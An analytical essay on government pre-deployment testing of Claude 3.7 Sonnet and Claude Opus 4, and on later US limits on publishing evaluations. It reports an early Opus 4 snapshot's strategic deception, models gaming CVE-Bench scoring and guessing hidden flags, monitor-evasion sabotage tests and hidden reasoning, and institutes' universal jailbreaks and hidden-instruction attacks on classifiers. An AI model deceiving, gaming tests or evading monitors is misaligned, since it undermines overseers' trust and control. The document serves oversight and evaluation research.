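The closest thing to a published government result is a sentence in Anthropic's submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development, which it had found in its own tests and "validated" through voluntary exercises with the two institutes. This sentence goes further than the system card because it gives the direction of a finding. If it is accurate, the institutes saw evidence that the model had become more useful for this purpose.

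It is weak evidence, though. "Validated" could mean that the institutes reproduced Anthropic's scores, reached a similar conclusion with different tests, or only reviewed the company's reasoning. The footnote does not clarify which, because it cites the June 2024 announcement of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that only UK AISI had tested. The letter also urged the new administration to preserve US AISI, so Anthropic had a reason to present the institute's work as useful.

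It is also unclear which improvements the institutes had confirmed. In Anthropic's published scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the planning trial, on the weapons knowledge questions and on a virology test with images. The gains Anthropic describes are mostly in the quality of the model's help. Anthropic found that the model gave better advice at key steps, made fewer mistakes at critical ones and could sustain longer exchanges. It is unknown whether the institutes had measured the same things or had stronger evidence of their own.

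In the Frontier Red Team's March post, Anthropic repeats the system card's sentence about the testing almost word for word and adds nothing further about it. Anthropic also writes that current models fell short of the thresholds at which it would consider them a substantially greater risk to national security, but it presents this as its own assessment, not either government's.

Two other organisations mentioned in the system card did publish under their own names. METR released a preliminary evaluation of the model on 4 April. Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs, posted a note about its part in Anthropic's cyber tests.

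The US and UK institutes do not appear to have published even a short notice of their pre-deployment testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither institute's site seems to have an account of it, although NIST lists an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek among the US institute's news, and UK AISI was still adding regularly to its blog in June 2026.

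## What the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card says about government testing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, and its *System Card* (2025) covers both. The card is 123 pages long, almost three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its passage on government testing is only slightly longer than the earlier card's, at about 90 words instead of 80, and again gives no results. The evidence mattered more this time because Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3.

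### Joint and independent testing

Anthropic states that US AISI and UK AISI carried out "joint pre-deployment testing" of Opus 4, then describes "independent assessments" of potential catastrophic risks in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. Both descriptions can be true, since in November 2024 the institutes called their exercise joint although each had run its own tests in every domain. "Independent" may mean that the institutes tested separately in this way, or only that the testers did not work for Anthropic.

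Anthropic described the Opus 4 testing as "joint", a word it had not used about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the description is accurate, the Opus 4 exercise resembled the two tests of late 2024, both of which led to published reports within a month of the model's release.

The Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card says that the institutes "will also receive a minimally redacted copy" of the capabilities report. It also says that their evaluations "complement our internal safety testing" and improve the understanding of risks before deployment, which implies that the institutes had some findings before the release. Anthropic does not describe those findings or say whether they agreed with its own.

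The passage also omits the dates of the testing, the length of access, the tasks and the model version. As in February, the three domains do not include safeguards. Leaving them out matters more for Opus 4, because the case for releasing a model under ASL-3 depends on how well its safeguards work.

### The two passages compared

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, February 2025 | Claude 4 card, May 2025 |
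|---|---|---|
| Models named | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the card's only subject | Claude Opus 4, one of the card's two subjects |
| Description of the testing | Pre-deployment testing under voluntary memorandums | "Joint" testing and "independent assessments" |
| Domains | Those in the RSP: CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy | The same three, with a focus on catastrophic risks |
| Stated use in the ASL determination | Anthropic "drew on this analysis" | None; the tests "complement" Anthropic's own |
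| What Anthropic shared | A copy of the capabilities report | A "minimally redacted" copy |
| Recipients | Both institutes and METR | Both institutes |
| When | Before the card came out | At some later time |
| Purpose of sharing | Feedback | None stated |

The institutes' work was probably part of the evidence for Opus 4's ASL determination. Elsewhere in the Claude 4 card, Anthropic lists "third-party assessments" among the evidence it gathered for the determination. That is also the title of the section on government testing, which covers only the two institutes. Anthropic explicitly connected their findings to the ASL determination in February but not in the May passage shown in the table. This omission doesn't necessarily mean that the findings counted for less in May. The word "complement" is also compatible with their being part of the evidence, since one set of tests can complement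 another and still affect a decision.

The change in what Anthropic shared is less likely to be only a difference in wording. In February, Anthropic had already given the institutes the report and asked for comments. In May, it promised to send the report, so the institutes apparently did not have the final text when the card came out. Unless they had seen a draft, they could not have compared the report with their own results before the decision. A late copy could still have been useful, because the policy allows outside comments to arrive that late and Anthropic was still studying the model.

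The meaning of "minimally redacted" is also unclear. As in February, Anthropic writes that it shares its "complete assessment" of CBRN risks with its pre-deployment evaluation partners. If those partners include the institutes, they received everything on CBRN weapons, and the redactions presumably concerned other parts of the report, such as commercially sensitive details. Outsiders cannot check this without a public copy. The wording doesn't prove that Anthropic had become more guarded, because the February copy may have had redactions that Anthropic did not mention.

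The system card's sentence on recipients no longer lists METR. But METR later published a review concerning Opus 4, so the omission doesn't show that it had lost access to Anthropic's material.

### Why Opus 4 received stricter safeguards

In its announcement of the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic cites its rule that a model needs them unless the company has determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic could not determine this for Opus 4, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

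The published scores show why the two models ended up at different levels:

| Test | Threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons planning trial, improvement over people without the model | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
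| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Hard software engineering problems | More than 50% solved | 37% | 40% |
| Removing near-duplicate data | 20% of attempts succeed | 28% | 33% |

Only the first four tests bear on the CBRN threshold, and their results are mixed. Opus 4 crossed the upper line on one virology task, but did no better than Sonnet 4 on the knowledge questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people had graded the answers. In the planning trial, Opus 4 did not exceed the improvement that Anthropic had defined as acceptable. Participants with the model scored 63% on average and those without it 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. At the extremes of both margins, the improvement ranges from about 1.3 to 6.3 times. The groups of eight to ten people were too small to settle the question, and Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3.

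Deloitte, which graded the plans, also updated its marking scheme. Under the new scheme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement was 1.53 times, compared with about 2.1 times in its own card. The lower figure makes Opus 4 look like a much larger step forward than it would to a reader who compared the two cards without noticing the change.

Deloitte's experts also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a biological weapon, though it made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

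The remark is weak evidence of what either government thought, because the institutes may not have been among those testers. Anthropic attributes the remark to its "external red-teaming partners", which it lists separately from its "pre-deployment evaluation partners" in the CBRN section. The second label fits the institutes better.

### What the institutes could have influenced

Anthropic had largely planned in advance to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, so a reassuring result from either institute would probably not have changed the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and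 it wanted to start improving them early.

The institutes had more room to influence whether ASL-3 was enough. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic has to determine that it does not need ASL-4. For CBRN weapons, ASL-4 concerns models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons. Anthropic describes its work on this threat as preliminary. Its evidence included a test in which one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned Opus 4 for two days. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On questions about creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%, a difference within the margins of error.

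Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was far from the ASL-4 threshold. Governments know things about state weapons programmes that a company does not, so their analysis could have been a useful check on this conclusion. The card doesn't say whether either government examined the conclusion.

Anthropic had to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, which requires more confidence than applying it as a precaution, and the passage on government testing does not mention Sonnet 4. One weakness in Anthropic's own evidence was that its planning trial used an earlier snapshot of the model that was "likely less capable". The company planned more testing but did not expect the result to change its decision. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

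The system card does not mention government testing of Sonnet 4, but the institutes may still have had access to it. They may have tested only Opus 4 because time was short and the stronger model's results gave a rough upper limit for the weaker one. Anthropic similarly ran its assessment of goals and honesty mainly on Opus 4, and did not test Sonnet 4 on simulated attacks across large computer networks. Opus 4's results are not a strict upper limit, however, because Sonnet 4 did slightly better on two of Anthropic's AI research tasks, and each model solved 22 of the 39 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran.

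Anthropic also wrote that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might return the model to ASL-2 if ASL-3 proved unnecessary. Feedback from the institutes after the release could have contributed to that evaluation.

### Other references to the institutes

Anthropic names the institutes in the passage on third-party assessments and in the section on chemical weapons, where it again credits their analysis without saying which model they examined. As before, Anthropic ran its own tests only in biology and left the chemical, nuclear and radiological tests to outside bodies.

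The institutes' chemical analysis therefore mattered more than "complement" suggests, since Anthropic ran no internal chemical tests. Anthropic's reliance on that analysis had a limited effect on the safeguards at launch, however. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which Anthropic notes initially covered only biological weapons. It was still considering whether to extend them to other CBRN threats.

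Anthropic does not mention either institute when describing how it chose and built the ASL-3 safeguards. It credits Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and a meeting of experts organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also describes a programme with the security company HackerOne that paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. The nearest reference to the British government is a citation of the *International AI Safety Report*, which DSIT published.

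The institutes may still have had a part in the work, since Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had helped it improve its defences. The May documents do not mention this help. The card has only a general statement that collaboration with "government partners" will help validate Anthropic's security measures, without naming the partners or the measures.

### How the card treats other outside testers

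Anthropic was willing to publish unfavourable findings from outside testers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot of Opus 4. The system card quotes Apollo's summary of eight findings, including that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside Anthropic.

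Anthropic responds that the early snapshot was too ready to obey harmful instructions from developers, partly because the company had accidentally left a dataset out of its training. Anthropic had not yet fixed this when Apollo ran its tests. It has no results from the same tests on the final model, but it believes, based on its own similar tests, that the final model behaves much like its other released models.

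Readers can assess this exchange because they know which version Apollo tested, what Apollo found, why Anthropic thinks the problem is largely fixed and which follow-up test is missing. The card has comparable details about Eleos AI Research, which interviewed an intermediate snapshot about its possible welfare and then checked its findings on the final model. For the two governments' tests, the card gives only the model's name and the subjects tested.

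As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic does not say which snapshot the institutes received. If they had the same early snapshot as Apollo, they could have found serious failures that no longer existed at release. A helpful-only version would not necessarily have given them the highest scores, since the final models outperformed their helpful-only counterparts on the first virology task. When Anthropic asked a helpful-only version for detailed instructions for making influenza virus, about 2% of its reasoning transcripts included plans to hold back some detail.

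### The revised card and later models

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists a new footnote and formatting corrections on 16 July, and a correction to some coding results on 2 September. The passage on government testing stayed the same, so more than three months after the release it still described the capabilities report as something the institutes "will also receive".

The revised card does not confirm that the institutes ever received the report, but this is not evidence that Anthropic failed to send it. Anthropic evidently corrected particular errors and left the rest of the text as it stood in May. The revised passage still calls the American body the US AI Safety Institute, a name that the Trump administration had dropped in June.

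Anthropic also changed how it reports government testing in a later card. Its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, has a section called "Third-party testing", with headings for UK AISI and Apollo Research but none for the American institute. The section is part of the alignment assessment, which examines how a model behaves, rather than the dangerous-capability tests. In the Claude 4 card, Apollo's review was the outside contribution to that assessment.

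In the later Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic put the "External testing" section in the introduction, where it takes up about a page at most. The Sonnet 4.5 card is the most useful of these system cards for tracing a government's findings, because a section under UK AISI's own name separates its work from that of its American counterpart. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic describes the work of "the institutes" together, so a reader cannot tell what either government contributed.

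## What else was published about the same models

Although the joint reports remained unpublished, outsiders could read a good deal about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 by the end of 2025. The US institute had published scores for Opus 4, and the UK institute had released research drawing on its tests of many models. Anthropic had published a long risk assessment of Opus 4 with an outside review. It had also described some weaknesses the institutes found, which it had left out of the system cards.

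### Anthropic's account of the safeguard tests

In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic lists only dangerous capabilities as subjects of the government testing. The institutes also attacked the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025). Each institute tested several versions of Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, which the company calls Constitutional Classifiers, on "models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1" before it released them.

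The testers got past early classifiers with hidden instructions and disguised requests. They also developed universal jailbreaks, methods that make a model answer many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions, and one of the universal jailbreaks led it to redesign the structure of its safeguards. The testers later built software that improved its own attacks step by step. The software had recently produced another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using in September to improve its defences.

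The testers had much deeper access than the chat interface British officials had settled for in 2023. Anthropic gave them prototypes of its safeguards, design documents, a record of known weaknesses and real-time classifier scores. It also gave them versions of its models with every level of protection, including none. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only versions were useful for measuring capabilities, so at least one institute could test some model without refusals interfering. It does not say which institute or model.

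This is Anthropic's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the attacks worked or how long they took to develop. Like the Claude 4 card, it does not distinguish between the two institutes. It also mixes findings from before and after release, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic redesigned its safeguards before launching Opus 4 or after the model was already on sale with the underlying weakness. The account does not mention Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

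### American scores for Claude Opus 4

CAISI first published its own results for Opus 4 on 30 September 2025, in an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that used Opus 4 and three OpenAI models for comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

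CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main findings, but mostly treats the American models as a group. For example, when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. If the 8% is a simple average of four models, the figure for Opus 4 alone could be anywhere from zero to 32%. The common technique is also a much easier test than the specialised attacks that Anthropic had described earlier that month.

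Individual scores for Opus 4 are in a later evaluation that CAISI published on 12 December, nearly seven months after the model's release. Its subject was Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Opus 4 was again there for comparison. These are five of the eight benchmarks, with scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
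|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (Cybench) | 46.9 | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 66.7 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 78.8 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 66.7 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Opus 4's Cybench score, 46.9%, is the most useful here because the institutes used the same benchmark in their 2024 joint reports. It is probably an average over repeated attempts, since solving 18 of the 40 challenges would give 45% and solving 19 would give 47.5%. The most comparable figure from November 2024 is therefore the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average success rate for a single attempt, 26.5%. This suggests that Opus 4 was considerably better at these tasks, although CAISI had had a year to improve its testing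 software. Anthropic's own result for Opus 4 is higher, at 22 of 39 challenges (56%), but a count of challenges solved should normally be higher than an average over attempts.

The CVE-Bench score calls for more caution. In a 28 November 2025 post on cheating in agent tests, CAISI reported that several models, including Opus 4, had passed the benchmark's automatic scoring without exploiting the intended flaw. The set CAISI examined had only 15 tasks, so passing one task this way on every attempt would add almost seven points to a model's score. Two weeks later, CAISI did not say whether it had removed such successes from Opus 4's score.

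The same post mentions unpublished American testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. CAISI searched old test logs "originally collected for other purposes", which included runs of the model on Cybench, the main cyber benchmark from the 2024 reports. Like all the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to guess the hidden strings, but it never succeeded. CAISI found no case in which it solved a challenge by looking up the answer online. CAISI presumably has a Cybench score for the model. It is unknown whether the logs come from the tests before the model's release.

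CAISI does not specify which version of Opus 4 it used in the comparisons. A study comparing Chinese models with American products would normally use the version on sale. None of the eight benchmarks measures how much a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, the subject that mattered most to Opus 4's ASL determination. In a March update, NIST (2026) lists evaluations of Chinese models separately from CAISI's national security evaluations, in which CAISI works with other agencies to assess cyber, chemical and biological abilities.

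### RepliBench and the pooled British results

UK AISI's RepliBench paper came out in April 2025, about two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered that model among others. RepliBench tests whether a model has the skills needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. These tasks simplify real actions, so a model that passes them might still fail outside the test.

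UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves to new machines and stay there.

These results only partly address the question Anthropic had to answer in February. Anthropic's autonomy threshold concerned a model's ability to do AI research, and a model could be good at renting a server without being a capable researcher. RepliBench also does not cover CBRN weapons. The paper appeared two months after the model's release, so some of the work could have started before then, and the date does not show which version UK AISI tested.

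The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), dated 18 December, describes the Trends Report as UK AISI's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are developing. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been out for almost ten months and Opus 4 for almost seven. The report combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems, but UK AISI does not label models or companies in it. Both Claude models fall within the period it covers, and their results are probably in the graphs.

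It includes biology, which UK AISI had left out of both joint reports in 2024. The best models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on the institute's open-ended biology questions. In another study, people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Anthropic's CBRN threshold addresses a similar concern. The 4.7 can't be compared directly with the 2.53 times that Anthropic reported for Opus 4 in its planning trial, because the first is a ratio of odds and the second is a ratio of average scores.

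The safeguard results more firmly suggest that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for at least one version of Opus 4's safeguards. UK AISI writes that it found universal jailbreaks for "every single system we've tested to date", and Anthropic had already confirmed that the institute tested the classifiers on its recent models. Anthropic's wording implies that Opus 4 was one of them. How hard it was to jailbreak is unknown. UK AISI reports that an expert needed ten minutes to break the first of two unnamed systems, released six months apart, and more than seven hours to break the second. It mentions Anthropic's classifiers as one example of the measures behind such progress, but this does not show that the second system was a Claude model.

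The release dates on the time axis of UK AISI's graphs are a poor way to identify Opus 4, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day. UK AISI also had access to some models before their release, or with safeguards that differed from the public version's, and it does not separate those results from the rest. So even readers who guessed the model correctly could not be sure which version was tested.

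UK AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then "primarily shared" its results "within government channels and with AI companies". The two named reports of late 2024 were therefore exceptions. In 2026 it did publish reports on named Claude models, but these were newer ones.

### The sabotage report and METR's review

On 28 October 2025, five months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic published a risk report on the model with two reviews, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the work as practice for a future requirement of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Once a model passes a capability threshold that none had yet reached, Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own.

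Anthropic (2025) uses "sabotage risk" for the chance that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk from Opus 4 is "very low, but not completely negligible", and bases this on three claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
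- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

In one test of the second claim, the model has to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, so it was much easier to catch than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic was not highly confident that these tests showed the models' full ability, and thought better prompting might noticeably improve their performance.

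Anthropic names the model and is fairly clear about versions. The report mainly covers the released Opus 4, though the alignment audit behind the third claim also covered earlier snapshots. It excludes harm in which people's bad intentions play a central role, which leaves out most of what the governments had tested for, including a person using the model to build a weapon or attack a computer network.

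METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk is low but lists three significant and nine minor problems with the report's argument. Its main objection is that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad intentions without writing them out in its reasoning. METR considers this unlikely and thinks the model is too limited for such concealment to create much risk.

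Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and saw the text that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged the removals reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them all. Anthropic reviewed METR's document before publication and made no changes. The process took about ten weeks. An outside body can therefore publish specific criticism of a Claude model while keeping the company's secrets, at least when the company has asked for the review.

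For its review, METR could interview only one employee and could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the model. It mostly assessed Anthropic's argument and evidence instead of running new tests. METR describes the unpublished material it received but mentions no findings from the US or UK institute.

### Why later results can't replace the missing reports

These publications add to what is known about the models, but a test of the released model doesn't show what an institute told Anthropic beforehand. For example, before the release of the model that scored 46.9% on Cybench, the American institute might have obtained a similar score and passed it on, tested a weaker snapshot and reported little to worry about, or found a problem in an early snapshot that Anthropic then fixed. The released model would score the same in each case, because it already included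 any changes Anthropic made.

Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot of Opus 4. The public knows this only because Anthropic included the advice in the system card, and nobody could have inferred it from tests of the final model. If the US or UK institute gave similar advice, later benchmarks would not reveal it.

Later tests also draw on knowledge the institutes did not have at the time. After UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. A model could therefore score higher in December than in May even if the May test was careful. To judge whether Anthropic made a reasonable decision, an outsider would need the evidence available before the release, including any disagreements between the governments and the company.

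## The 2026 order to stop publishing US evaluations

Neither institute appears to have announced a decision not to publish on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. That was more than a year after Opus 4 came out, so the instruction cannot be why the results went unpublished in 2025. The instruction started a public argument about whether the US government should publish such assessments.

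### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer systems in government and in critical services such as hospitals and banks. One section, on testing AI models, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

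The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, lead the benchmarking process, which measures how good a model is at cyberattacks. They set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for publishing them.

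Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

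A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three agencies must consult. The secretary acts through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The order does not name CAISI or restrict its reports, so any ban on publication came from a separate instruction.

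### The reported instruction

The Journal's story appeared on 9 June and relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary of it, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, several administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

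The officials were reportedly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One such model was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had first given only to selected organisations so they could look for security flaws. The dispute was also partly about which officials would control testing, because some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

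Accounts differ on whether the instruction was temporary. Gizmodo describes a pause, while *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a direction to stop, citing "multiple people familiar with the matter". A pause could have ended once the framework was ready in August, but no official seems to have announced its end. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

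Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. His office released the letter on 30 June with a statement, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

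The letter shows that a senator from the president's party took the story seriously, but it does not confirm the instruction, because Budd cites the Journal as the source. Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, but it more naturally means that the director decides which models are covered.

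### What CAISI had published, and what it published afterwards

A month before the order, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Judging by NIST's list of updates and its separate evaluation pages, only five had led to a public report on a named model or group of models. Two more reports came out after the reported order.

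| Published | Model or models assessed | Developer | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | Both institutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | Both institutes |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | US |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | US |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | US |
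| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | US |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Both institutes |

Five reports out of more than 40 evaluations is less than one in eight, and the true share may be lower. NIST gives the total directly after describing tests under CAISI's agreements with developers, so the total may cover only those tests. None of the announced agreements is with a Chinese company, so in that case only the two reports from 2024 would count, which is less than one in 20. NIST does not explain whether it counts each model, snapshot or round of testing as one evaluation. The total presumably includes the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

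By June 2026, the US institute had not published a report on an American model for almost 18 months, so the practice that the instruction ended had already lapsed for the models Americans use most. The instruction mattered more for future evaluations, because CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now had "updated" memorandums. The updated terms, including any on publication, do not appear to be public.

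CAISI also kept publishing assessments of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July on its cover but gives a market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the published version more than five weeks after the Journal's story. The 21-page report covers general ability, cyber skills and safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, with an update on 12 August. The two institutes could evidently still test a model together and publish the results within days.

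The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview, the first version of the model that had reportedly alarmed officials. ExploitBench is a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on it, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the three American models with some of their safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

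The instruction may never have covered reports on foreign models, or officials may have relaxed it after Budd's letter, which praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek. Either way, American models could still appear as reference models, as Opus 4 had in 2025.

### The unpublished testing framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the testing metrics were also secret. CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still not public on 10 September.

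Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. Its case is about the rules for testing rather than the CAISI results covered by the June instruction, so even a complete victory would not oblige the government to release any CAISI evaluations.

The first documents arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

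On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all the defendants that it was withholding every record it had found, 30 in total. It supplied an index that describes each record without revealing the contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index:

- **The framework itself:** seven pages, dated 31 July.
- **A draft executive order on AI security:** seven pages, dated 24 May. The government cites this draft as its record on legal authority.
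- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The messages in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. At least one model must have counted as covered by then, unless officials applied the label later. The index does not list the companies that took part.

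The government claimed four exemptions under the Act, for national security, information protected by a 2015 cybersecurity law, confidential business information, and internal deliberation and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus she expected an agreement on a production schedule. If the two sides agreed only on a schedule, the government could keep to it and still claim exemptions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions applied.

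### CAISI's independence from the White House

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not identify the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about it.

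If the account is accurate, White House officials gained regular contact with the testing staff, whose publications some of those officials had reportedly already stopped. The officials could influence what the testers examined or concluded as well as what became public, but the story gives no example of an altered finding. Some people quoted in general terms thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

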